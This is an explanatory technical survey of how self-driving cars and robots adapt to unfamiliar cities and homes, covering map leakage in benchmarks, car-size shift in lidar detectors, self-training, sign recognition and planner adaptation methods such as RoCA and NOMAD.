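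A car that depends on a map has to stay inside the mapped area, so the edge of that area becomes one of its operating limits. An outdated map is harder to deal with than a missing one. If a lane has moved, the map's lane layer may guide the car into the wrong place. If a building is gone, the three-dimensional layer used for localization no longer matches the scene. *SceneEdited* (2025), a dataset of outdated city maps, reports that methods for updating the three-dimensional layer are still very limited.

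Waymo's cars compare live sensor data with the map. When they detect a change, they can reroute and alert the rest of the fleet, and the mapping team checks some changes before making them permanent in the map. Rerouting and alerts work only if the sensors detect the change in time. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* calls reliable detection of every local change an open problem.

### Drawing the lane map live

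Online mapping networks avoid the survey by drawing a local lane map while the car drives. Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in *MapLightning*. One part of the network extracts features from all the camera images, and a second projects them onto a grid representing the road from above. A third part outputs each lane divider, road boundary or pedestrian crossing as a line through a series of points. The map typically covers 60 by 30 metres around the car.

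The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. A predicted line counts as correct if its Chamfer distance from the real line, roughly the average gap between them, is below a threshold. Average precision is higher when a network finds more of the real lines and adds fewer false ones. mAP averages this over three thresholds, usually 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m, and over the three types of line.

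For several years, this score mostly measured performance on familiar streets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023) examined the two most popular datasets, nuScenes, from Boston and Singapore, and Argoverse 2, from six American cities. Both datasets separated training and test recordings by time, but the cars had driven the same streets repeatedly. In nuScenes, about 80% of the validation samples and 85% of the test samples were within 5 m of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the figures were 45% and 42%.

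A network could recognize a building or sign and recall the lanes next to it. Lilja and colleagues show an example in which a network correctly drew a side road that no camera could see and a lane divider hidden behind trucks.

Researchers retrained mapping networks on new data splits that used separate streets for training and testing. The score of MapTRv2, the best camera-only network on nuScenes, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on that dataset and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. The researchers also gave MapTRv2 four times as many training samples from the same nuScenes streets. This raised its validation score by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on separate streets, which is hard to explain unless the network had memorized the training streets.

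Scores fell further after a move to another city. With Argoverse 2 divided by city, MapTRv2 averaged 45.5, about ten points below its score on unfamiliar streets in familiar cities. On nuScenes it averaged 21.4, but that was not a complete change of city, because the training data always included Boston and part of Singapore.

By 2026, scores on separate streets had roughly doubled, largely with help from overhead images. *AerialFusionMapNet* (Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues, 2026) combined images from the car's cameras with aerial photographs, and *ReSMap* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used stored satellite images. *NavMapFusion* (2025) added an ordinary navigation map instead. The table gives mAP on nuScenes. The last four rows use a slightly different separation of streets than Lilja and colleagues used, so they aren't strictly comparable with the first.

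| Network | Added to the cameras | Overlapping streets | Separate streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapTRv2, tested by Lilja and colleagues | Nothing | 72.7 | 26.2 |
| MapTracker, a 2024 network | Nothing | – | 40.3 |
| *NavMapFusion* | Navigation map | – | 35.6 |
| Lengerer and colleagues | Aerial images | 84.4 | 54.7 |
| Kim and colleagues | Satellite images | 84.9 | 54.9 |

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar streets is still about 30 points. Overhead images also help less with lane dividers, which a car needs to stay in its lane, than with other features. Kim and colleagues' method scored 69.5 on pedestrian crossings, compared with 45.9 for MapTracker, but 36.6 on dividers, compared with 30.0.

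Mapping with cameras alone has improved too. On the split by Lilja and colleagues, even the lightweight version of Zheng and colleagues' network scored 10.1 points above MapTRv2 on nuScenes and 16.2 above it on Argoverse 2. More varied training data may help as much as better design. *Mapping like a Skeptic* (2025) found that all the methods it tested did better on Argoverse 2 than on nuScenes and suggested that the dataset's six cities were the reason. But Argoverse 2 also has about four times as many samples, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of variety.

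### Prior maps or ordinary navigation maps

An HD map is a legitimate source of information about road the car can't see, such as lanes behind a truck or a side road out of view. The leaky tests gave the networks this information by accident. A map is also much more precise than a live prediction, which can be off by 1.4 m, or 40% of the width of a 3.5 m lane, and still count as correct at the loosest threshold. Engineers can also use a surveyed map to prepare for a new place, as Wang and colleagues did when they trained a driving policy in simulation on a map of the target city.

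Ordinary navigation maps are cheap and cover most roads, but they lack detailed lane geometry, so the car has to work it out live. They seem to help only a little on unfamiliar streets. In the comparison by Lengerer and colleagues, NavMapFusion scored 1.5 points above StreamMapNet, an older network that used only cameras. Errors in the map can also do harm. When the NavMapFusion researchers removed more than 70% of the map's lines, the network did worse than with no map. Randomly leaving out 10% of the lines during training made it more robust. *SDTagNet* (2025), which uses OpenStreetMap data, found that such maps also make memorization worse when training and test streets overlap.

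These scores show that results from familiar streets are poor evidence of how well live mapping will work in a new city, so a company that relies on it should test it on streets that were not in the training data. The scores don't show how well a car can drive without an HD map. nuScenes covers only about 5 km², far less than a company can record, and a car may follow its lane safely even if the network misses a crossing 25 m behind it. Cars from the British company Wayve drive without HD maps.

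A robotaxi service has strong reasons to use a prior map. Its cars drive the same streets thousands of times, which spreads the cost of the survey, and no driver is there to correct a misread lane. A car sold to the public may go anywhere, so surveying every road in advance is much harder to justify, especially while a driver is supervising.

*RTMap* (2025) proposes a middle course. On the first pass through an area, the car has no prior map and offers only basic functions such as lane centring and emergency braking. Its recordings then become a map that is used and corrected on later passes. Robot vacuums already work this way, but on a public road a mistake on the first pass can injure someone, so a person has to stay at the wheel until the map is good enough.

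## Recognizing objects and road users in a new place

Even a perfect map of a new city doesn't show cars, cyclists or pedestrians, so a driverless car has to recognize them with its sensors. After a move between countries, its software may still find most nearby cars but misjudge their length and width. Engineers can correct much of that error with a few published statistics. Road signs and household objects are harder, because a new place may contain kinds that weren't in the training data.

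### From laser points to boxes

A 3D detector outputs a box for each object, with a position, size and heading, plus a category and a confidence score. A common design for lidar works like this:

1. Divide the space around the car into small cells, often 10 cm wide, and summarize the laser points in each.
2. Combine the cells into a grid that represents the scene from above.
3. Place template boxes, called anchors, all over the grid. A car anchor is usually close to the average size of the cars in the training data.
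4. For each anchor, estimate how likely it is to contain a car and how to shift, turn and resize it to fit. Then remove duplicates.

The resizing is usually a multiplication. If the anchor is l_a long and the network outputs r, the box gets the length

l = l_a × eʳ

The usual size of local cars affects the detector in two ways. Engineers use it to set the anchor size by hand, and the network learns typical corrections to that size during training.

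The weights matter because laser pulses reach only the sides of a car that face the sensor. If they hit only the rear of a parked car, the points show its width and height but not its length. The network has to estimate the length from the cars in its training data, and many of the cars in German data are hatchbacks about 4 m long.

With a single camera, an error in an object's estimated size can also cause an error in its estimated distance. An object of height H that appears h pixels tall through a lens with a focal length of f pixels is at distance D = fH/h. A network may not compute this formula explicitly, but the same ambiguity between size and distance affects it. If it uses a height of 1.53 m for a car that is actually 1.79 m tall and 30 m away, it will place the car at about 25.6 m.

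### German boxes on American cars

To measure how much this matters, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained the lidar detector PointRCNN on each of five public datasets and tested it on all five. KITTI comes from Karlsruhe and the nearby countryside; Argoverse from Miami and Pittsburgh; Lyft's from Palo Alto; Waymo's from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco; and nuScenes from Boston and Singapore.

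The scores here are average precision (AP), which researchers also use for online mapping. A detection counted as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box was above 0.7. IoU is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. On unobstructed cars within 30 m in Waymo's cities, the detector trained on Waymo's data scored 85.3 and the one trained on KITTI scored 11.9. The opposite move was about as bad. On KITTI, the Waymo-trained detector scored 13.1 and the KITTI-trained one scored 82.5.

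Differences in average car size between the datasets may explain this. The last two columns give the IoU when the average KITTI box is placed exactly on the average car of the other dataset.

| Dataset | Width (m) | Height (m) | Length (m) | IoU in 3D | IoU from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 1.62 | 1.53 | 3.89 | 1 | 1 |
| Argoverse | 1.96 | 1.69 | 4.51 | 0.645 | 0.713 |
| nuScenes | 1.96 | 1.73 | 4.64 | 0.613 | 0.693 |
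| Lyft | 1.91 | 1.71 | 4.73 | 0.624 | 0.698 |
| Waymo | 2.11 | 1.79 | 4.80 | 0.532 | 0.622 |

For Waymo, the German box (1.62 × 1.53 × 3.89 = 9.64 m³) lies entirely inside the American one (18.13 m³), so the IoU is 9.64/18.13, or 0.53. The detection fails the test even though its position and heading are perfect. Real scores don't fall to zero, because cars vary in size and the network partly adjusts its boxes to the laser points.

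Two checks support this explanation. When Wang and colleagues lowered the required overlap between predicted and true boxes (IoU) below 0.4, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well on KITTI as the one trained on it, so they had been finding the cars but drawing inaccurate boxes. The researchers then corrected each detected car's size without changing its position or heading, which raised the KITTI-trained detector's score on Waymo's data from 11.9 to 77.1.

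The drop is therefore less alarming than the score of 11.9 makes it seem, because a badly sized box is much safer than a missed car. But if the box around a parked pickup truck ends 0.9 m before the truck does, a car that relies on the box may still pull back into the lane too soon after passing.

Wang and colleagues' main remedy, statistical normalization, needs only the average car size from the target place. They resized every labelled car in the source recordings by the target average minus the source average, scaled the laser points inside to match, and fine-tuned the detector on the altered recordings. They also tried adding the difference to the detector's output and, separately, fine-tuning on ten labelled scenes from the target place.

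| Correction | KITTI to Waymo (AP) | Waymo to KITTI (AP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Add the size difference to each output box | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Statistical normalization | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Fine-tune on ten labelled scenes | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Train on the target dataset | 85.3 | 82.5 |

Adding the difference in average car size to the predicted boxes works badly because the network has already partly adjusted to the new sizes, so the corrected boxes overshoot the true size. Ten labelled scenes from the new place work better than average car sizes and are cheap for a company about to survey a whole city, though the averages are even cheaper. Wang and colleagues found that cars sold in the United States were 0.75 m longer on average than those sold in Germany, and normalizing with sales figures worked only slightly less well than with the datasets' own averages.

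Geography explains only part of the gap. The datasets were recorded with different lidars, and Waymo's labels group cars with all other vehicles, including trucks, which raises the category's average size. When both datasets came from the United States, normalization helped less and sometimes made results worse.

### Changing the anchor

Engineers can also correct the size without retraining. Eskandar (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*, compared nine detectors, seven of which use anchors, and changed the anchors' dimensions only at test time. For the SECOND detector, trained on Waymo's data and tested on KITTI, this raised average precision (AP) from 16.4 to 66.8. The gain was only 2.6 points when SECOND was tested on nuScenes, where cars are closer in size to those in Waymo's data. Across three such moves, AP improved in 20 of the 21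 combinations of detector and move.

These gains are somewhat inflated, because Eskandar chose each anchor by trying different values on labelled recordings from the target place. The best anchor was always smaller than the training anchor, even when the target's cars were larger on average. Something besides average size must affect which anchor works best, so a company can't rely on the local average to give the best result. It needs a small labelled set to find the right value.

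Still, an anchor is only three numbers, so a company could store separate anchors for each city and leave the shared weights alone. This would avoid any loss of accuracy in the old city. Training one detector to handle every car size can reduce its accuracy on the original data. When Eskandar randomly resized the cars during training, SECOND's score on KITTI rose to 41.9, but its score on Waymo's data fell from 57.4 to 49.0.

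The study also found that detectors trained with a 64-beam lidar lost accuracy on 16-beam data, but that removing beams from the training recordings recovered most of it. One detector's AP for cars rose from 54.1 to 71.6, compared with 72.7 for a detector trained on 16-beam data. In rainy Kirkland, detectors trained on Waymo's clear-weather recordings did at least as well as detectors trained in Kirkland's rain. A company moving to a wet city may therefore gain less from local recordings of rain than it expects.

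### Training on the detector's own labels

Recording a new city is easy, but drawing boxes around its cars by hand is expensive. Self-training uses the detector's own output as labels instead. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *ST3D*, developed a version that researchers still use: *Towards Cross-Platform Generalization* (2026) applies it to move a detector from one robot platform to another. It works as follows:

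1. Train the detector on labelled source recordings, randomly resizing the cars.
2. Run it on unlabelled target recordings. For each box, it also estimates the IoU with the true box.
3. Use boxes with an estimate of at least 0.6 as labels. Treat anything below 0.25 as background, and leave the boxes in between out of the training.
4. Match the new labels with those from the previous round and keep the higher-scoring box of each pair. Drop boxes that go unmatched for three rounds.
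5. Train on these labels while gradually distorting the scenes more, and return to step 2.

When a detector was moved from Waymo's data to KITTI, this method raised its AP from 27.5 to 61.8, compared with 73.5 for a detector trained on KITTI's own labels. Without the random resizing in step 1, AP reached only 34.8. If a detector draws cars too long, its labels are also too long, and training on them reinforces the error. Missed objects cause a similar problem. If the detector never finds three-wheeled taxis, step 3 treats them as background, and the next round trains the detector to ignore them.

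*ST3D++* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) explains that each round of wrong labels pushes the network's weights in the wrong direction, and the network then produces more wrong labels. Stricter filtering doesn't necessarily help. In a version of ST3D that also used local car sizes, raising the threshold in step 3 from 0.6 to 0.7 reduced AP from 73.4 to 66.2, because too few cars remained to learn from. A filter can also miss a systematic error if the detector makes it with high confidence.

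When a detector trains on its own labels, labels from a second source can keep it from reinforcing its mistakes. Zhao, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Multi-Modal Assistance for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Point Cloud 3D Object Detection*, used large pretrained vision models, reasoning that similar cars look alike in photographs even when their laser points differ. An image detector supplied extra labels for cars more than 30 m away, where lidar detectors are weakest. They also trained the lidar network to bring its internal description of each car closer to those from an image model and a text model, though the finished detector needs only lidar.

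Their method closed 84% to 93% of the gap between an unadapted detector and a locally trained one in a move from the nuScenes dataset to KITTI, but only 32% to 49% in a move from Waymo's data to nuScenes. Car sizes differ little between Waymo's data and nuScenes, but nuScenes was recorded with a much sparser lidar, so hardware probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. A robotaxi company that brings the same cars to its next city wouldn't have that problem, so such benchmarks may exaggerate the difficulty of its move.

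The second source can also be other networks or other sensors. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Contrastive Learning* (2025) combines labels from several models. *When the City Teaches the Car* (2026) takes labels from roadside sensors. A detector trained in a rural area had an AP of 59.2 for cars in a town, and fine-tuning it on the roadside labels raised that AP. For cyclists, the fine-tuned detector reached an AP of 76.1, compared with 68.5 for a detector trained from scratch on the same labels.

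Wozniak, Hansson and colleagues (2024) wanted to use car datasets for a delivery robot that travels on pavements with a 16-beam lidar. Their method, *UADA3D*, avoids self-made labels because these can reduce accuracy. While the detector learns from labelled source data, a second network learns to classify whether an object came from the source or the target, using the detector's internal features. Training also changes the detector to make this classification harder. This reduces the distance between the two places in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, but it can't guarantee that the same features have the same correct answer in both.

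### From Singapore to Boston with generated images

A newer approach is to generate training images of the target city. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. The model receives the lane lines and object boxes from a real Singapore scene, and a description of Boston's appearance that another model derived from unlabelled video. The generated images look like Boston but keep every car and lane where it was in the Singapore scene, so the original labels remain valid.

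The researchers also built a benchmark, CityTransfer-Bench, in which models are trained on the Singapore part of nuScenes and tested on the Boston part. It covers detection, segmentation (labelling the area around the car by type) and planning. Higher scores are better for the first two.

| Training data | Detection (mAP) | Segmentation (mean IoU, %) | Planned paths that collide | Average path error (m) |
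|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 10.18 | 43.47 | 0.442% | 1.045 |
| Singapore and generated images | 13.06 | 50.84 | 0.350% | 0.984 |
| Singapore and Boston | 16.45 | 76.01 | 0.373% | 0.871 |

The generated images closed almost half of the gap in detection but less than a quarter of it in segmentation. This gap is probably overstated, because the two-city models had more than twice as much real training data, and many of the Boston test scenes may come from streets in that data. The same kind of overlap inflated the scores of online mapping networks. The planning result is weaker evidence for CityGen, because a simple image enhancement method reduced the collision rate almost as much, to 0.353%.

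CityGen mainly addresses covariate shift in appearance. It keeps the original boxes and lanes, so when it makes Singapore scenes look like Boston, the cars are still the size of Singapore's and still drive on the left. A company would have to correct car size and driving side separately.

### Signs and signals

Road signs vary more between countries than cars do. According to *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024), an international treaty defines more than 300 kinds of sign, but only 83 countries have signed it. *TSCLIP* (2024) collected 46 kinds that occur across ten countries or regions and found that even stop and no-parking signs look different from place to place. A recognizer trained in one country usually needs retraining or fine-tuning for another.

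Pretrained models reduce this work. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled over a million images of 454 kinds of sign and tested models on regions left out of the training. CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text, did well on those regions and on rare signs. *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* uses a large multimodal model to compare a photographed sign with templates from a sign database. Engineers would mainly have to supply a new country's templates to use this method there.

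A car that recognizes a signal must also know what it means locally. In Ontario, a flashing green light gives drivers turning left priority over oncoming traffic, while in Austria it warns that the green phase is about to end. This change in meaning is called concept shift, and the remedy is a local rulebook. Companies can also store permanent signs and their meanings in the map, as Zhao and colleagues did in a road test. But a map can't include the stop sign that swings out from a school bus, and Waymo's cars had trouble with school buses in Austin.

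### Objects in the home

Household objects vary with income as well as country. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues tested five commercial recognition services and one research model on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries. They used 117 kinds of object and counted an answer as correct if any of a system's first five guesses was right. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower in homes with monthly incomes below $50 than in those with incomes above $3,500. It was 15 to 20 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States.

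Some objects looked unfamiliar, such as a bar of soap in Nepal that all six systems mistook for food. Others were in unexpected places, such as toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom. DeVries and colleagues also point to the training images, which came disproportionately from richer countries and were often found by searching for English words. The difference is likely to be much smaller for a robot that moves between two flats in the same city.

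Their figures are for systems from February 2019 and are a poor guide to the accuracy of current ones. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), a closer study of the causes, annotators compared 14,000 of the photographs with typical examples of the same object. They recorded differences in pose, size and style, and whether something blocked the view.

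Labels are part of the problem. Dollar Street files some objects by their use, so a cooling pot may appear under "refrigerator". *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) records name and function separately, so a straw mat has both its own name and the function "object used for sleeping". A robot asked to make the bed needs the function to identify the right object and the name to handle a mat differently from a mattress.

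Robot vacuums need to recognize far fewer things than driverless cars do, but some of these are hard to detect. A lidar on top of the robot scans above a cable or a pet's mess, so vacuums that avoid them generally use a camera at the front. Some also project a light pattern that shows the height of low objects. The maker trains the recognition network on images from many homes before sale. In a new home, the vacuum normally uses this network without further training (zero-shot), and making a new map doesn't retrain it.

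The maker can compensate for some uncertainty by making the robot cautious. If spreading pet waste through a flat is 100 times as bad as leaving a small patch of floor dirty, the robot should go round any object with more than about a 1% chance of being pet waste. This threshold assumes that the robot's confidence scores are accurate. After a move, the owner can lay a spare cable on each type of floor and watch what the robot does. A dark cable on a dark floor is a good test because there is little contrast for the camera to detect.

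## Driving decisions in an unfamiliar city

Even if a driverless car recognizes every vehicle, cyclist and sign around it, its planner still has to decide when to merge, how fast to take a bend and where on the road to drive. Many planners are neural networks trained on recordings of human drivers, whose driving depended partly on the city they were in.

### What a planner learns from its source city

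The usual training method is imitation. The network receives a recorded scene, predicts what the driver did next, and adjusts its weights to make the driver's actual choice more likely. This doesn't separate general rules from local ones. If everyone in the recordings kept right, the network can learn to keep right without using the map's information about traffic direction. It also learns the usual lane widths, how tight turns are, typical speeds, the gaps drivers accept when merging, and how readily other drivers let them in.

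Wang and colleagues moved a driving policy from Boston to Singapore in simulation, and also tried the reverse. In one Boston scene, the policy trained in Singapore controlled four cars and kept them on the left. Two met head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end, three of the four had collided, two had left the road and none had reached its goal. The table shows why trips failed across all scenes before any adaptation.

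| What went wrong | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Hit another vehicle | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Both | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Ran out of time | 20.5% | 33.3% |
| All failed trips | 57.7% | 63.3% |

Collisions made up a small share of the failures. Far more often, the cars drove off the road or didn't arrive in time, so unfamiliar road layouts seem to have caused more trouble than other traffic. But the test couldn't show much about the effect of local driving habits, because the same policy controlled every moving car. A Boston policy in the simulated Singapore met only copies of itself, which all merged the way Boston drivers do.

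### Boston and Singapore without adaptation

Most published results on moving a planner between cities come from open-loop tests. The planner receives a recorded scene and plans a path for the next few seconds, but it never controls the car. Researchers then measure the path error, which is the average distance between the planned positions and the human driver's, and the collision rate, which is the share of planned paths that would have hit another road user.

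*RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) used the nuScenes dataset to test two planners in cities where they had not been trained. Both planners turn camera images directly into a path. One of them, SparseDrive, had a path error of 0.90 m in Singapore after training only in Boston, and 1.01 m in Boston after training only in Singapore. When trained on both cities, it had an error of 0.65 m over the whole test set.

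But Singapore isn't uniform. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) also trained SparseDrive on Boston alone and scored it separately in three Singapore districts.

| Test area | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

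The planner's path error was almost the same in Queenstown and One-North, but its collision rate was more than four times as high in One-North. A company that tested the planner only in Queenstown would underestimate its collision rate in One-North, and measuring only path error would not reveal the difference.

The Boston figures are probably inflated. The cars that recorded nuScenes drove the same streets repeatedly. This repetition raised the scores of online mapping networks, and it may also help a planner that works from camera images. Part of the drop in Singapore may therefore come from driving on new streets, and would also occur in an unfamiliar part of Boston.

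Road layout alone can greatly affect how well a driving agent performs in an unfamiliar town. *Dreaming Across Towns* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2026) trained an agent in two towns of the CARLA simulator and tested it in two others, with the same weather and no other traffic. The agent completed 85.6% of its drives in one unfamiliar town and 36.6% in the other.

### Fine-tuning on local driving

The most direct remedy is to record people driving in the new city and fine-tune the planner on their choices. Yasarla and colleagues tried this with two planners. It cut path error in Singapore by 40% for SparseDrive but by only 4% for VAD.

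Their own method, RoCA, adds a codebook of example situations, each paired with a path that a human driver took. The planner describes its current situation as a list of numbers, e. RoCA assigns e to a group of 64 examples with similar paths, such as gentle left turns. It then predicts a path with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown value from known values in similar cases:

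path = w̄ + κ(e, B) κ(B)⁻¹ (W − w̄)

B contains the 64 example situations, W contains their paths, and w̄ is the average path. The function κ measures how similar two situations are. The prediction starts from the average path and moves toward the paths of the examples most similar to e. The same calculation gives a variance, which is larger when e resembles none of the examples.

In the source city, the planner trains on both recordings of human driving and RoCA's predictions. In the target city, the predictions can replace the recordings. The planner then trains on camera images labeled with RoCA's predicted paths, with less weight given to uncertain labels. The table shows the results of the move from Boston to Singapore.

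| Training | VAD: path error | VAD: collisions | SparseDrive: path error | SparseDrive: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston only | 1.245 m | 0.430% | 0.904 m | 0.174% |
| Boston only, with RoCA | 1.178 m | 0.211% | 0.791 m | 0.154% |
| RoCA, then Singapore images | 1.025 m | 0.192% | 0.711 m | 0.132% |
| Fine-tuned on Singapore drivers | 1.193 m | 0.263% | 0.544 m | 0.114% |
| RoCA and Singapore drivers | 0.946 m | 0.178% | 0.492 m | 0.096% |

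RoCA halved the collision rate of the planner VAD in Singapore before VAD had trained on any data from the city. Images labelled by RoCA helped VAD more than recordings of local drivers used without RoCA, but the recordings helped more for SparseDrive, the better planner.

The labels are probably less reliable when the new city drives on the other side of the road. In Boston, right turns are tight and left turns cross the oncoming lanes in a wide arc. In Singapore, the reverse is true. A codebook built from Boston driving presumably contains few tight left turns, which makes it a poor source of labels for them, while recordings of Singapore drivers contain plenty.

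A company may not need to process everything it records. Yasarla and colleagues used the variance to pick the 15% of Singapore training scenes for which RoCA's predictions were least certain. Fine-tuning SparseDrive with RoCA on those scenes reduced the path error to 0.561 m, achieving 83% of the improvement available from all the scenes. With 15% chosen at random, the error was 0.633 m. Ordinary fine-tuning on a random 5% reduced the error only from 0.904 to 0.891 m.

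### Self-play on a map of the new city

Wang and colleagues replace local recordings with practice. Their method, NOMAD, takes a policy that learned by imitation in the source city and lets it drive in a simulated version of the target city. It works as follows:

1. Collect a lane map of the target city, its speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density.
2. Run a scenario generator, which places cars on a stretch of the map without overlaps and gives each one a goal. It supplies no examples of how to drive. Eight scenarios for each of 3,200 stretches make 25,600.
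3. Let copies of the policy drive all the cars for up to nine seconds. This is self-play, because the policy practises against itself.
4. Give each car 1 point for reaching its goal, and take away 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.
5. Adjust the policy to earn more points, with a penalty for straying from the source policy. Repeat for a billion steps, which takes 72 hours of computing on one data-centre graphics processor, and save versions along the way.

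The fifth step maximizes

J(θ) = J_PPO(θ) − λ × average of D(π⁰ ‖ π_θ)

Here π⁰ is the source policy, π_θ is the policy in training, and λ is 0.08. J_PPO is the objective of proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if it earned more than expected and limits the size of each change. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's choices differ from the old one's after the same observation o:

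D(π⁰ ‖ π_θ) = Σₐ π⁰(a | o) ln [π⁰(a | o) / π_θ(a | o)]

Suppose the source policy steers right with a probability of 90% and left with 10%. If the new policy changes this to 80% right and 20% left, D is 0.04. If it changes this to 10% right and 90% left, D is 1.76. Small adjustments therefore incur only a small penalty, while the policy reverses an old habit only if doing so earns enough points to offset a much larger one.

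The penalty is needed because the three-part reward doesn't include comfort or courtesy. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy by self-play without imitation or the penalty, it reached nearly all its goals but moved less like a human driver.

Self-play on Singapore's map with NOMAD raised the success rate there from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on the saved version of the policy, and cut the share of trips on which a car left the road from 36.0% to 0.9%. Imitating 3,200 recorded Singapore scenes gave a success rate of only 55%. A policy trained with both the recordings and self-play did only modestly better than NOMAD, so the map provided most of the benefit. Self-play on Boston's roads improved driving in Singapore much less than self-play on Singapore's map did.

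The percentages depend on the simulator. When Wang and colleagues replayed the recorded drivers' movements, rounded to the simulator's fixed set of steps, only 88% of the trips counted as successful. A score of 94% therefore doesn't mean the policy drives better than people.

NOMAD's simulation is also simpler than a real street. The policy receives the exact positions of nearby vehicles instead of camera images, and the simulation moves the car directly from one position to the next without modelling steering or tyre grip. The map may omit kerbside parking and private entrances. Since every car runs the same policy, it can't learn from self-play how people in Singapore signal that they are letting someone in. After adaptation, about 0.7% of trips still ended in a collision. At nine seconds a trip, that is roughly one crash for every 20 minutes of driving. Wang and colleagues present NOMAD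 as a way to adapt a policy with few resources, after which the policy would need further validation before it drove on a real road.

### Choosing an existing expert or retraining

A company that already operates in several places could try to avoid retraining by keeping a version of the planner for each place and, in a new city, using whichever suits the scene. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *To Route or to Adapt?* with a planner that has four experts, each a small set of extra weights trained for one area. The four areas were two university campuses, a suburb and a closed test site. The new places used for testing were a research campus, a suburb and an open park in Aichi, Japan.

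The main score is lateral offset, the farthest a planned path moves sideways within eight seconds, relative to the direction of the car's starting lane. This measure is crude because a path that correctly follows a bend has a large offset, and a car that stays parked has none.

The default was to use the geographically nearest expert everywhere, which gave a mean offset of 13.7 m on 24 scenes. Li and colleagues tried eight ways of choosing an expert for each scene, and none improved on the default. The closest, at 15.9 m, used conformal prediction, which puts error bounds on a model's outputs. Another used a network that distinguished the four training areas perfectly but sent most of the new scenes to an unsuitable expert, so recognizing familiar places evidently didn't help it match a new place to the one it resembled.

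They then calculated how much a perfect selector would help by taking the path with the lowest offset in every scene. The mean fell by only 0.9 m, because all four experts usually did badly in the same scenes.

Distance was an unreliable guide too. For all three maps, the nearest expert was the one trained on a campus in Nagoya, which was also the best. But in a suburb next to another training area, the expert trained in that area did 1.4 m worse than the Nagoya one, and in a dense urban district the nearest expert was the worst of the four.

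Retraining worked much better. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the planner on 20 scenes from the new suburb, mixed with 200 from the old areas, which took about five minutes on a consumer graphics card. They needed no recordings of human driving because they computed the reward from the map and the route. On scenes outside the training set, the mean offset fell from 12.4 to 6.9 m. That average also covers the campus and the park, although the 20 local training scenes all came from the suburb. Results with five or ten scenes varied widely between training runs, so 20 is a sensible minimum for this planner.

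A company with no local scenes can train on distorted versions of its old ones. Li and colleagues rotated lanes by up to 45°, bent them and deleted some of their edges, then retrained the weights that all the experts share. Combined with one of the experts, the retrained weights reduced the offset in the park, the strangest layout, from 31.9 to 11.1 m. They raised it by about 3 m each on the campus and in the suburb, which have more ordinary layouts.

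Each map had only four to ten stretches of road, and the new scenes contained no other vehicles. These results concern the shape of the planned path and do not show how a retrained planner would behave in traffic.

### Forgetting the source city

Fine-tuning a planner for a new city changes weights that it also uses in its old one. If all the training scenes come from the new city, fine-tuning will make changes that improve driving there even if they make driving in the old city much worse. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It matters most to a company that runs one version of its software everywhere.

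When Li and colleagues fine-tuned only on the 20 new scenes, the offsets in the four old areas rose by a combined 17 to 38 m, depending on the method. The planner with the lowest offset in the new places, 4.0 m, had one of the largest increases in the old areas.

Replay limits the damage by mixing old scenes into the training. A change that worsens driving in the old scenes then lowers the total reward, so the training tends to avoid it. With ten old scenes for every new one, the combined increase in the old areas was only 0.9 m. Replay did little for the new places, where methods without it scored about as well or better. Its main drawback is that the company has to keep recordings from every city it serves and use them in each update.

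NOMAD also penalizes the new policy for straying from the old one, but it compares the two only in simulated scenes from the target city. The penalty keeps the driving human-like in Singapore, but it doesn't measure whether the policy still drives on the right in Boston.

Keeping separate weights for each city avoids forgetting altogether. A company can freeze the main network and train a small adapter for Singapore that cars in Boston never load. The company then has more versions to test and maintain, and an improvement made for one city doesn't automatically carry over to the others.

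### Adapting while the car drives

Test-time adaptation skips the training stage and adjusts the planner on the road. The method of Fang and colleagues changes only the scaling and offset values in some of the network's normalization layers, which keep internal signals within a suitable range. In SparseDrive, that is 7,680 of 86 million parameters. For each new camera frame, the software does the following:

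1. Measure how undecided the object recognition is. If it gives an object a probability q, the uncertainty is −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.
2. Compare the car's present position with the position that the planner predicted for it one frame earlier, and square the distance.
3. Add the two numbers and change the parameters slightly to reduce the sum.
4. Keep each parameter close to its recent average.
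5. Recalculate the prediction from the earlier frame. If the change didn't bring it closer to the car's actual position, undo the change.

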